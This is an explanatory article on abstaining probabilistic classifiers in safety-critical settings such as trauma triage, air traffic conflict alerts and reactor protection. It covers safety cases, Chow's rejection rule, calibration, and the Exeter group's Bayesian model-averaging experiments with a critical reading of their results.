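# Bayesian and other probabilistic classifiers in safety-critical systems: abstention, assurance evidence and regulation

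## What it means for a safety-critical classifier to be unsure

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might label a scan "tumour" or "no tumour", or a pair of aircraft tracks "conflict" or "no conflict". Programmers can write the sorting rules by hand. In machine learning, they instead collect examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in a general-purpose model until its outputs match most of those answers. A probabilistic classifier also gives a probability for each class, such as 97% for "no tumour" and 3% for "tumour".

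An ordinary classifier always returns a class, even when the evidence for it is weak. A classifier that can abstain withholds its answer when the highest class probability is too low, and leaves the case to a doctor, a controller or a simpler backup device. Many papers call this rejection or deferral. Researchers have studied abstention since at least 1970, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research.

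### Safety cases and failure on demand

Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Medical diagnosis, air traffic control and nuclear plants depend on such systems, and good trial results are rarely enough to get a new one into service. The people responsible for it often have to present a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Because the case applies to a given environment, one made for a classifier that reads scans from one type of machine does not automatically cover scans from another type.

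*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice of writing safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), a safety case for a car's software lists the hazards and the goals that address them, follows each goal through increasingly detailed requirements to the software itself, and gives the results of the checks at each step.

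Some safety cases also quantify failure. A reactor's shutdown system sits idle until something goes wrong, so engineers measure its reliability by the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when needed, rather than by failures per hour. A pfd of 10⁻⁴ means one failure in 10,000 demands on average. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), this is the lowest pfd that can currently be justified for a single computer-based safety system. The guide allows higher pfds, up to about one failure in ten demands, for less important functions.

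If a system's true probability of failure on demand (pfd) is p, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁴, this chance drops to 1% at about 46,000 tests, the number the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives for 99% confidence. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real demands and the testers notice every failure. A classifier that gets 99% of its cases right is wrong a hundred times as often as a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ fails, so an accuracy that would look excellent in a research paper can fall far short of what a shutdown system needs.

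### Why there is no full specification to check against

Engineers come to trust ordinary safety software partly by testing it and partly by writing down what it must do and checking the code against that text. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, they must be able to trace every requirement to code and tests, and all code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works correctly, as Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a task force of regulators and technical bodies from nine countries similarly asks for complete, unambiguous requirements and for code that reviewers can trace to them.

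Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a pedestrian detector. Salay and Czarnecki use pedestrians as an example of a category that rules capture only in part, so people need examples to fill in the rest. A rule that fits upright adults, for instance, will miss a child crouching behind a pram. This is why developers turned to learning from examples.

Training examples can't replace the missing specification. A specification covers every possible input, even if there are infinitely many, while a training set is a finite list that may not represent the rest. A model's agreement with its training set is also weak evidence that it is correct, because training largely ensures that agreement. These problems are worst for rare events. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) notes that leaving requirements implicit in the data is part of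 the appeal of machine learning, but becomes a serious problem for safety incidents, which are rare.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the software methods recommended in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, remain usable when a model lacks a specification or people cannot interpret it. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods were usable. With a specification but a model that people cannot interpret, 97% of the testing methods were usable, but only 26% of the verification methods were. A deep neural network that recognises pedestrians both lacks a specification and is hard to interpret.

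Most classifiers, once trained, always return the same output for the same input, so randomness is a smaller part of the problem than some accounts suggest. Zietsman stresses that AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, which is true of chatbots that sample their words. Even when a classifier's output is repeatable, engineers cannot trace its millions of learned numbers back to requirements. A report from the European aviation regulator, which Zietsman quotes, describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

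*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists the lack of a specification as its first challenge, with safety requirements scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and experts' knowledge. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. The nuclear task force nevertheless holds that its positions still apply to machine learning, so a developer who wants to use a learned classifier in a reactor's safety system must meet a demanding traceability clause.

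Developers can write only a partial specification. Under AMLAS, they should set concrete requirements for the outputs that affect safety, always including requirements for performance and robustness. These requirements mostly concern error rates, and abstention changes how developers count errors.

### Right, wrong or no answer

A classifier that can abstain gives a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer for each case. A wrong answer is a confident error, where "confident" means only that the highest class probability passed the threshold for answering.

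Two quantities summarise the counts. Coverage is the share of all cases that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the cases it answers. In the notation of Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, let f(x) be the classifier's answer to input x, let y be the true class, and let g(x) be 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if it abstains. Then, with every error counted equally:

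coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

selective risk = P(f(x) ≠ y and g(x) = 1) / P(g(x) = 1)

The table gives made-up counts for one classifier on the same 1,000 cases, with three settings of the threshold.

| | Always answers | Moderate threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered and right | 961 | 891 | 698 |
| Answered and wrong | 39 | 9 | 2 |
| Abstained | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Coverage | 100% | 90% | 70% |
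| Selective risk | 3.9% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

With the moderate threshold, the classifier abstains on 100 cases, of which it would have got 30 wrong and 70 right. Raising the threshold further adds 200 abstentions but prevents only seven more errors. Researchers plot this trade-off as an error-reject curve, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes as the usual way to show how such a classifier performs.

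Selective risk is not a probability of failure on demand, because its denominator excludes abstentions. Multiplying it by coverage gives the rate of confident errors across all cases, which is 0.90 × 1.0% = 0.9%, or nine in a thousand. Someone or something still has to handle the 100 abstentions, and whether an abstention counts as a failure depends on what the rest of the system does next.

### Chow's rule

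Some methods choose the threshold to put a statistical bound on selective risk. An older approach, from C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers, derives it from costs.

Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains when its highest class probability, p, is below 1 − d, where d is the loss from abstaining on a scale where a right answer has a loss of 0 and an error has a loss of 1. If the classifier answers, its best choice is the most probable class. That answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is also 1 − p. Abstaining has a loss of d whatever the true class is, so answering has the lower expected loss when p > 1 − d, and the two choices are equal when p = 1 − d. Because following the rule minimizes expected loss on each case separately, no other rule can have a lower expected loss over all cases.

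With two classes, the highest probability is never below one half, so the classifier never abstains if d is above one half. Abstaining reduces expected loss only when the loss from abstaining is small relative to the loss from a mistake.

Real losses do not come on a scale from 0 to 1, but only the ratio of the abstention loss to the error loss matters. Suppose an error has a loss of 100 and an abstention has a loss of 5, perhaps because a specialist spends a few minutes on the case. Then d = 5/100 = 0.05, and the classifier should abstain when its probability of being correct is below 95%. Answering has an expected loss of 3 at a probability of 97%, which is less than the loss from abstaining, and 10 at 90%, which is more.

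This version of Chow's rule treats all errors alike, which is seldom right in safety work. A false alarm may stop a reactor for a day, while a missed alarm may do far more harm. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) extends the rule to unequal losses, which gives each answer its own threshold. Suppose the losses are still 5 for abstaining and 100 for a false alarm, but 1,000 for a missed alarm, and let q be the probability of danger.

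- Answering "danger" has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − q), which is below 5 when q is above 95%.
- Answering "safe" has an expected cost of 1,000 × q, which is below 5 when q is below 0.5%.
- Between 0.5% and 95%, the classifier should abstain.

The threshold for answering "danger" is still 95%, but the threshold for "safe" has risen to 99.5%. If the probability of danger is 3%, a classifier using the equal-loss rule would answer "safe", because 97% exceeds that rule's threshold. Under the new losses, that answer has an expected loss of 30, six times the loss from abstaining.

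Hu's formulas also let the cost of abstaining depend on the truth. This is realistic where abstaining causes a delay, because delay does more harm when the danger is real. If abstaining costs 50 when the danger is real and 5 when it isn't, the probability required to answer "safe" hardly changes, but the probability required to answer "danger" falls from 95% to about 66%. The classifier should then raise the alarm in many cases that it would otherwise have passed to a person. However, Hu remarks that while the application may supply the costs of errors, the costs of abstentions are generally unknown.

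### When the probabilities are wrong

Everything above takes the class probabilities as given, but a real classifier only estimates them. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The objection is correct but a little too strong, because the rule uses the probability only to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With d = 0.2, a true probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%, because both are above 80%. A classifier's estimates can therefore be quite inaccurate and still produce the same decisions as the exact probabilities, provided no error moves a case across the threshold.

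A classifier's probabilities are often wrong. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that they are hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks. A network may assign 99% probability to answers that are right only 90% of the time. If it abstains only below 95%, it would answer these cases when it should abstain, with an expected loss of 10 per case instead of the 5 for abstaining.

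The usual test of a classifier's probabilities is calibration, which means that they match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the predictions to which the classifier gives a probability of 90% should be correct. Checking this requires labelled cases that were not used in training. If a neural network is poorly calibrated, one common fix is to divide its raw scores by a constant, fitted on such cases, before converting them to probabilities.

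Calibration helps set Chow's threshold correctly, but it does less to improve the choice of which cases to abstain on. Rabanser shows that recalibrating confidence scores without changing their order cannot correct errors in that order. At 90% coverage, the classifier in the table abstains on the 100 cases with the lowest scores. This recalibration changes all the scores, but the same 100 cases still rank lowest, so the same nine confident errors remain. To remove those errors without abstaining on more cases, the classifier needs scores that rank them lower.

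### Overlapping data and missing data

A score can mislead because "unsure" covers two situations. In the first, the classes overlap. Two diseases may look alike on a scan, for example, and more scans of the same kind will not tell them apart, though a blood test might. In the second, the classifier has seen little or nothing like the input before, and more examples would help. Statisticians call uncertainty from noisy or overlapping data aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of data epistemic. Hendrickx and colleagues make the same distinction between abstentions, which they call ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection.

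Chow's rule was designed for cases where classes overlap. It assumes that the probabilities are known and specifies what to do when they are close to even. A lack of data creates uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A single figure such as 97% does not show this uncertainty, because it could be based on ten thousand similar cases or on none.

Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, trained a classifier to predict from the readings of two distance sensors whether a wall-following robot was making a sharp right turn. The training examples covered only a small part of the range of possible readings. Accuracy was almost 100% on the training examples and 66% on the test examples, but the classifier was still highly confident in regions where it had no training data.

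A classifier that learns a boundary between classes can give its highest confidence to the input that least resembles its training data, because its confidence grows with distance from that boundary. The boundary usually runs through the region where examples of the classes mix. Confidence works well there because the examples show how much the classes overlap. Far from the boundary, where there are no training examples, confidence is high because the distance is large, even though the boundary's position relative to that region depends mostly on the type of model.

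Gu and Easwaran's remedy adds a separate check without changing the classifier. The check divides the input space into boxes, scores each box by how densely training examples fill it, and rejects inputs from the sparse boxes. In their experiments, error rates were on average higher in boxes with low scores. A group at the University of Exeter pursued another approach for safety-critical uses, which compares the predictions of many plausible models and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty.

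Calibration does not expose this problem, because it is a property of averages. Suppose a classifier gives 98% to each of 10,000 scans and gets 9,800 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. Suppose also that 500 of the scans come from patients with metal implants, who hardly appeared in the training data. The classifier could be right on 99.5% of the ordinary scans (50 errors in 9,500) but only 70% of the implant scans (150 errors in 500).

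If an error carries a loss of 100 and an abstention a loss of 5, the confidence threshold for answering is 95%, and the classifier answers all 10,000 scans. Its 200 confident errors produce a total loss of 20,000. Abstaining on only the 500 implant scans would have reduced that to 7,500, with 5,000 from the 50 remaining errors and 2,500 from the abstentions. But the reported probabilities do not distinguish those 500 patients from the rest.

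## The case for averaging over many plausible models

Many models usually fit the same training examples about equally well. They give similar answers for inputs that resemble many of those examples, but they can give very different answers for an unusual input, such as a scan of a patient with a metal implant. Developers normally keep only one of these models, so they never see the disagreement. From 2003, the University of Exeter group argued that a safety-critical system should keep many of the models, average their predictions and abstain where they disagree.

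Fieldsend, Bailey and colleagues (2003), in *Bayesian Inductively Learned Modules for Safety Critical Systems*, made it a central requirement that a learned module give a meaningful measure of confidence with each prediction. Bailey, Everson and colleagues (2004) explained why in *Representing classifier confidence in the safety critical domain*. Computer scientists have traditionally wanted programs they can prove correct, but a learned classifier will always make some mistakes, and the dangerous ones are those its users believe. If it returns only a class, users can judge a prediction only by the classifier's error rate on the test set, which they have to assume applies equally to every case.

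### From one model to a weighted average

Bayesian model averaging starts with a family of candidate models and a prior, which is a weight for each candidate before anyone looks at the data. The statistician multiplies each weight by the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training labels. Rescaled to add up to one, the results form the posterior, which measures how plausible each model is given both the prior and the data. The averaged prediction is

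p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here x is the new input, y a possible class, D the training data and θ the parameters of one model. The first factor in the integral is that model's prediction, and the second is its posterior weight.

Suppose only three models are plausible, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and they give tumour probabilities of 90%, 80% and 40%. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 77%. A developer who kept only the most plausible model would report 90%.

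Bailey and colleagues justify the average with the decision-theory result that averaging over the posterior is the best choice when nobody can identify a single true model in the family. The result depends on the family and the prior. Posterior weights measure only how plausible each candidate is relative to the others, and they add up to one even if every candidate is badly wrong.

### Sampling the models

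Model families used in practice contain far too many models to list, and the integral rarely has an exact solution. The Exeter group approximated it with a four-step procedure based on Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws models at random in proportion to their posterior weights.

1. Start with any model, and multiply its prior by its likelihood.
2. Change its parameters at random, and calculate the same product for the new model.
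3. If the new product is higher, move to the new model. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one. Otherwise stay, and count the old model again.
4. Discard the early part of the chain, which still depends on the starting point. After that, save a model at regular intervals.

A proposed model that is half as plausible as the current one therefore has a 50% chance of acceptance. Because step 3 uses only a ratio, nobody has to calculate the total over all models, which is the hard part of the problem. In the long run, the chain visits each model in proportion to its posterior weight, so a plain average of the T saved models approximates the integral:

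p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) × [p(y | x, θ₁) + … + p(y | x, θ_T)]

The Exeter group typically discarded 10,000 steps and then saved every seventh model until it had 5,000 or 10,000.

This basic version assumes that all the models have the same number of parameters. Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, do not, because each extra question adds parameters. The reversible-jump variant, which the statistician Peter Green published in 1995, adds moves between models of different sizes. It pairs each move that adds a question with one that removes it, and corrects the acceptance probability for how often the chain proposes each. The average can then include both small and large trees, so the developer does not have to fix the size beforehand.

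### Nearest neighbours and distance

For most of its early tests, the group used a simpler family. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training examples closest to the new input and chooses the most common class among them. The statisticians Holmes and Adams published a probabilistic version in 2002, with a second parameter, β, that controls how strongly the neighbours affect the probability:

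p(y = c | x, k, β) = exp(β S_c) / Σ_q exp(β S_q)

S_c is the total weight of the neighbours in class c, and the denominator sums over all classes. In the simplest version, every neighbour has a weight of 1/k, so S_c is the share of neighbours in class c. If eight of ten neighbours are labelled "tumour" and β is 3, the probability of a tumour is exp(2.4) / (exp(2.4) + exp(0.6)), or about 86%.

That probability would be the same if all ten neighbours were very far away. Bailey and colleagues therefore weighted each neighbour with a tri-cube kernel, a function that falls smoothly towards zero as distance grows. If distance cuts all the weights in the example to a tenth, the exponents become 0.24 and 0.06, and the probability of a tumour drops to about 54%. If the weights are zero, both exponentials equal 1 and the probability is 50%. Bailey and colleagues considered it especially important in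 safety-critical work that a classifier not strongly favour either class for an input unlike anything in its training data.

### The uncertainty envelope

An ordinary reject region depends only on the averaged probability. A classifier might abstain, for instance, whenever that probability lies between 40% and 60%. Bailey and colleagues objected that two inputs can have the same average while the models behind it differ widely on one and hardly at all on the other. They plotted the sampled models' predictions for three test points and found three lopsided distributions of very different widths. A standard deviation would describe such shapes poorly, so they counted models instead:

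1. Average the sampled models' probabilities, and take the class with the highest average as the answer.
2. Classify the same input with each sampled model separately.
3. Calculate the share of models whose class differs from the averaged answer.
4. Abstain if that share exceeds a chosen threshold.

The uncertainty envelope is the region of inputs where the classifier abstains under this rule. With 5,000 models and a threshold of 1%, the classifier abstains if more than 50 of them disagree with the averaged answer, and with a threshold of zero it abstains if any of them disagrees.

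The two rules can give opposite results. In the tumour example, the average of 77% is outside a reject region of 40% to 60%, so the classifier would answer. However, models with 20% of the weight put the probability of a tumour below 50%, so an envelope with a 1% threshold would make it abstain. If every model instead put the probability at 55%, the reject region would make the classifier abstain but the envelope would not, because all the models are on the same side of 50%. The envelope therefore detects a shortage of data, which lets the models differ, but misses cases where the classes overlap and every model correctly gives a probability close to 50%.

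Counting how many models agree on a class also cancels much of the benefit of the distance kernel. Far from the training data, each model's probability may be only 54% or 51%, but if all the models put the same class slightly ahead, the classifier still answers. A reject region would make it abstain in this case.

### A test with a known best answer

Bailey and colleagues first tried the envelope on artificial data from five overlapping clouds of points, two belonging to one class and three to the other. Because they had chosen the distributions, they could calculate that the best possible classifier would get 9.3% of the test points wrong. They trained on 250 points and tested on 1,000. The averaged classifier made 98 errors and the single most plausible model made 99, so averaging made almost no difference to accuracy.

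At a threshold of zero, the classifier abstained on about 100 of the 1,000 points and made about 70 confident errors, which the Exeter papers call "sure incorrect". About 28 of the abstentions therefore replaced errors. That is nearly three times as many as abstaining at random would have caught, but the selective risk was still almost 8%. Bailey and colleagues describe the trade-off as roughly one percentage point fewer confident errors for each extra point of abstention, but their own endpoints give less than a third of that reduction.

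The threshold could not go any lower. All 5,000 models agreed on the remaining 900 points, so the method could not single out any of them as uncertain.

The group then repeated the test with training sets of different sizes, using a 1% threshold. As the training set grew, the models converged and the share of abstentions fell, roughly as a power of the number of examples. Bailey and colleagues suggest using this trend to estimate how much data a developer would need to eliminate abstentions. But the rate of confident errors converged on 9.3%, the error rate of the best possible classifier. With enough data, every model places the boundary correctly, so the models agree even near it and all the unavoidable errors become confident errors. A developer who wants the classifier to abstain on those cases also needs a threshold on the probability.

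### Trauma patients

In its medical trials, the group predicted whether seriously injured patients would live or die. One data set came from London's helicopter emergency medical service (HEMS), with 16 measurements per patient and equal numbers of survivors and deaths. The other came from the Trauma Audit and Research Network (TARNB) and covered severely injured patients in National Health Service (NHS) emergency departments, more than a quarter of whom died. For these patients, the classifier used the same four variables as the NHS's existing model: age, type of injury and two severity scores.

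Bailey and colleagues give their results as percentages. In patients, with a 1% threshold for disagreement, they are:

| | HEMS | TARNB |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 158 | 1,091 |
| Test cases | 158 | 1,091 |
| Errors if the classifier always answers | 30 | 140 |
| Abstentions | 16 | 101 |
| Errors that abstaining prevented | 4 | 43 |
| Errors that as many random abstentions would prevent | 3 | 13 |
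| Confident errors left | 26 | 97 |
| Error rate if it always answers | 19.0% | 12.8% |
| Selective risk | 18.3% | 9.8% |

On the TARNB patients, the envelope caught more than three times as many errors as random abstention would have, with between two and three patients referred for each error caught. The NHS's existing model made about 148 errors on the same patients and gave no measure of confidence. Bailey and colleagues report that misclassification fell to "just 9%", which is the 97 confident errors divided by all 1,091 patients. Among the 990 patients the classifier didn't refer, the error rate was nearly 10%.

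On the HEMS patients, the envelope was hardly better than picking 16 people at random. Even with a threshold of zero, about 16% of all patients were still confidently misclassified, which Bailey and colleagues call "not encouraging". Averaging did improve accuracy here, since the single most plausible model had an error rate of 22%.

The sampled models differed only in k and β. They used the same 158 training cases, 16 measurements and distance calculation, which weighted every measurement equally. Suppose a patient has one fatal injury but otherwise resembles the survivors. Most of the nearest neighbours will then be survivors, so every model will predict survival, whatever its k and β. The models agree because they share a flaw, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Some of the 26 errors may also have been unavoidable, because patients with the same measurements can have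 different outcomes. The trial's results cannot distinguish these errors from those caused by the shared flaw.

Bailey and colleagues blamed the reliance on a single family of models and proposed averaging over several families at once. *Confidence in classification* (Krzanowski, Fieldsend and colleagues, 2006) took a partial step towards this. It compared three nearest-neighbour families, namely a simple one, the standard one with both k and β, and an adaptive one that also learned how to scale and rotate the measurements. On a data set of radar returns from the ionosphere, the adaptive family classified 98.0% of cases correctly, against 94.7% for the other two. But it made more confident errors than the others over most of the range of abstention rates, and the group could not explain this reversal. Chance may have played a part, as the test set had only 151 cases.

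The trauma trials also count all errors equally, so the published totals do not separate survivors who were predicted to die from patients who died but were predicted to survive.

### The envelope against an ordinary reject region

Krzanowski and colleagues tested whether counting models works better than thresholding the averaged probability. On five two-class data sets, they ran the envelope at three levels of agreement, then adjusted the reject region, nearly always to leave the same number of confident errors as the envelope. They called the differences "very slight".

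On the 1,000 artificial points, requiring 99% of the models to agree led to 32 abstentions and left 98 confident errors. A reject region with a threshold of 57% left the same number of errors with 34 abstentions. On 70 sonar echoes, both methods left eight confident errors, but the reject region abstained three times and the envelope six. The reject region also allows higher abstention rates. A developer who is able to refer half the cases can raise the probability threshold until half are referred, whereas the envelope can't abstain on any more cases once it requires all the models to agree.

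Krzanowski and colleagues still preferred the envelope, mainly because its threshold is easier to interpret. Its thresholds were familiar confidence levels of 80%, 95% and 99%, while the matching probability thresholds were figures such as 51% or 57%, which few people would have chosen in advance. They also preferred it because it extends easily to more than two classes and works with classifiers that do not produce probabilities.

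An envelope level of 99% means that 99% of the sampled models agree, not that the answer has a 99% chance of being right. On the artificial data, the classifier answered 968 points at the 99% level and got 98 of them wrong, an error rate of 10%. On the HEMS patients, the error rate was 18%. Schetinin, Fieldsend and colleagues reason in *Comparison of the Bayesian and Randomised Decision Tree Ensembles* that if 998 of 1,000 models agree, the expected probability of misclassification is 0.2%. Their own group's trials contradict this. A safety case that used the share of disagreeing models as the error rate would understate the risk many times over.

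### Bayesian trees and randomised trees

A developer can also make models disagree by deliberately varying them, without Bayesian weighting. Schetinin and colleagues compared the two approaches using decision trees. For the Bayesian version, they ran reversible-jump chains from many random starting trees. For the randomised version, they built 200 trees, choosing each question at random from the 20 best candidates. Both classifiers abstained unless at least 99% of their trees agreed. The table gives percentages of all test cases, first for the artificial data and then for seven public data sets.

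| Data | Accuracy, Bayesian | Accuracy, randomised | Abstentions, Bayesian | Abstentions, randomised | Confident errors, Bayesian | Confident errors, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 87.6 | 87.1 | 34.4 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| Wisconsin | 99.1 | 97.7 | 18.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Votes | 95.4 | 95.2 | 44.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Pima | 79.7 | 80.2 | 62.1 | 14.6 | 4.4 | 18.7 |
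| Vehicle | 69.9 | 71.9 | 96.9 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 27.4 |
| Image | 94.3 | 94.2 | 76.6 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Ionosphere | 95.3 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 16.5 |
| Sonar | 81.4 | 78.3 | 97.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 35.6 |

Schetinin and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian trees are superior because they make far fewer confident errors with about the same accuracy. The trees also abstain far more often. On the sonar data, they made no confident errors but answered only one or two of the 70 test cases.

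Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the relative costs of errors and abstentions. On the artificial data, the Bayesian trees made 9.0 percentage points fewer confident errors but abstained 24.6 points more often. If an error costs 100, this is worthwhile as long as an abstention costs less than about 37. If each abstention leads to a specialist's review costing 5, the Bayesian trees are clearly the better choice. On the vehicle data, they abstained on 97% of cases, so a hospital or control room would have little reason to install the classifier.

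Some of the figures for the randomised trees cannot be right. If 99% of the trees agree on a wrong class, the averaged answer will almost certainly be wrong too, so the confident-error rate should not exceed the total error rate. Yet on the ionosphere data the randomised trees are 94.4% accurate, a total error rate of 5.6%, while their confident-error rate is listed as 16.5%. The image and sonar rows have the same problem. The margins are also very wide, at 16.5 ± 18.4 for the ionosphere figure. The artificial data give a sounder comparison, and they show a large difference, 2.3% against 11.3%.

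Even there, using the same agreement level for both methods is an uneven test. A fairer one would adjust the levels until both classifiers abstained equally often and then compare their errors. Schetinin and colleagues came closest to this on the Wisconsin breast tumour data, where they varied the required agreement from 90% to 100%. They found rather similar average rates of abstention and confident error for the two methods, and credited the Bayesian trees mainly with more consistent results across training runs.

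The amount of disagreement also depends on the family of models. On artificial data of the same design, with the same 99% level and nearly the same accuracy, the nearest-neighbour classifier abstained on 3.2% of points and the Bayesian trees on 34.4%. Thousands of differently shaped trees can disagree far more than nearest-neighbour models with only two parameters. A developer who chooses the family therefore also affects, perhaps without noticing, how often the classifier will abstain.

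Sampling adds its own distortion. Changing a question near the top of a tree changes which examples reach every question below it, so the chain rarely accepts such a change and tends to get stuck on one basic structure. To address this, the Exeter group restarted the chain from a new random tree, 50 times on the artificial data. Schetinin, Partridge and colleagues concede in *Experimental Comparison of Classification Uncertainty for Randomised and Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles* that such short chains seldom settle into the distribution they are supposed to sample. Some of the disagreement among the Bayesian trees may therefore come from the restarts rather than the posterior.

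### Aircraft conflict alerts

The group's other main application was Short-Term Conflict Alert (STCA), a system that warns air traffic controllers when radar tracks suggest that two aircraft may soon come too close. In *A Bayesian Methodology for Estimating Uncertainty of Decisions in Safety-Critical Systems*, Schetinin, Fieldsend and colleagues (2006) trained Bayesian trees on data from NATS, the UK's main air traffic service. The data contained 2,500 radar cycles, each a snapshot of one pair of aircraft, and 984 of them were labelled "alert". The trees used 12 features, mostly the aircraft's velocities and the distances between them.

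On the first of five runs, the averaged trees misclassified 14.3% of the 1,250 test cycles, or about 179. They classified the other 1,071 correctly, but only about 785 of those (62.77% of all cycles) with confidence at the 99% level. The classifier would therefore have abstained on at least 286 cycles that it had classified correctly. Schetinin and colleagues do not give the number of confident errors, which is the figure a safety case would need most. It could be anywhere from zero to 179.

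The test may also have been too easy. Each pair of aircraft contributed about 40 cycles on average, so the 2,500 cycles represent only about 60 encounters. Schetinin and colleagues say they used half the cycles for training and half for testing, but they don't mention keeping all the cycles from an encounter in the same half. Snapshots taken six seconds apart are very similar, so a classifier trained on one will easily classify the next.

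Experts can read a single tree but not thousands, so the group also developed a way to extract one small tree that reproduces as many of the ensemble's confident and correct answers as possible. In four of the five runs, this tree made fewer errors than the most plausible single tree. On the first run, for which Schetinin and colleagues report the comparison, the full ensemble did better than any of the single trees. An expert who relies on the extracted tree also can't see how much the models disagree, which was the reason for averaging them.

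Later work refined the sampling. *Bayesian Predictive Modelling*, which also used conflict-alert data, addressed the tendency of MCMC to collect too many oversized trees.

 

*Bayesian learning of models for estimating uncertainty in alert systems* (2018) used flight data from Heathrow airport and reached 82.1% accuracy in reproducing the output of the existing alert system, including its mistakes. This figure does not measure how well the models recognised danger. The method abstains when the variance of the models' predictions is too high, although Bailey and colleagues had warned in 2004 against relying on such simple summaries. The Bayesian method left less uncertainty in the predictions than bagging, which trains each model on a different random resample of the data, but this is an improvement only if the extra answers it gives instead of abstaining are right.

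### What NATS used

NATS did adopt a product of the Exeter research, but it was an optimiser for the settings of NATS's existing alert system, not a learned classifier.

That system compares every possible pair of aircraft every few seconds, discards those too far apart to matter, and checks the rest with three filters. One extends both aircraft's paths in a straight line, another looks for aircraft already too close, and the third deals with turns. The system has about 1,550 adjustable parameters, according to Everson and Fieldsend's *Multi-Objective Optimisation of Safety Related Systems*, because different types of airspace need different settings. NATS staff tuned the parameters by hand, using a database of about 170,000 recorded encounters.

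Everson and Fieldsend automated the search for 912 of these parameters. Their program keeps a collection of settings in which any setting that raises more genuine alerts than another also raises more nuisance alerts. It copies one setting, changes about a fifth of the parameters at random and runs the alert system on the recorded encounters. It keeps the new setting unless an existing one is at least as good on both counts. After 6,000 rounds and 12 days of computing, the program had found 76 settings. They ranged from one that raised alerts for 38.5% of the serious encounters and 0.1% of the harmless ones to one that raised alerts for 67.9% of the serious encounters and 3.7% of the harmless ones. Several settings beat the hand-tuned one on both counts.

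Everson and Fieldsend report that regulators are "very uneasy" about black-box techniques such as neural networks. The optimiser avoided this objection because it changed the alert program's settings but not the program itself. Fieldsend and Everson argue in *Improving Air Traffic Safety* that the existing safety case still applies, since NATS staff could in theory have found the same settings by hand. This is convincing for the program's structure, but new settings change which encounters raise an alert, so the evidence on performance needs checking again. Everson and Fieldsend themselves wanted skilled staff to inspect the values.

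Conflict alert also had lower stakes than a reactor's shutdown system. Everson and Fieldsend describe it as "not strictly" safety-critical, because it only advises controllers, who have other means of keeping aircraft apart. According to the University of Exeter's *Ensuring air traffic safety*, NATS used the optimiser from 2007 to 2010 and found configurations up to 10% better than judgement alone had produced. NATS stopped using it after a reorganisation and changes in its practices. The optimiser never needed the kind of safety case that Everson and Fieldsend had looked forward to, one for a purely statistical classifier whose parameters have no physical meaning.

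### Averaging neural networks

The Exeter models were small. A nearest-neighbour model has two parameters and a conflict-alert tree has about 50 questions, whereas a modern image classifier has millions of weights. Standard MCMC would have to go through the whole training set at every step, so neural network developers use approximations that need less computation.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of the same network, often five, each trained from different random starting weights. It is closer to the randomised trees than to the Bayesian ones, because every network counts equally and nothing guarantees that the networks represent the posterior. Five networks are also too few for a 1% disagreement threshold, which would require all five to agree.

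Developers therefore often measure disagreement from the probabilities themselves. They calculate the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures how evenly it spreads over the classes, and subtract the average entropy of the separate predictions. If two networks put the probability of a tumour at 99% and 1%, the average is 50% and the entropy difference is large, indicating that the networks disagree. If both put it at 50%, the average is the same but the entropy difference is zero, indicating that the evidence is evenly balanced according to both. Unlike the envelope, this calculation gives a separate figure for each kind of uncertainty.

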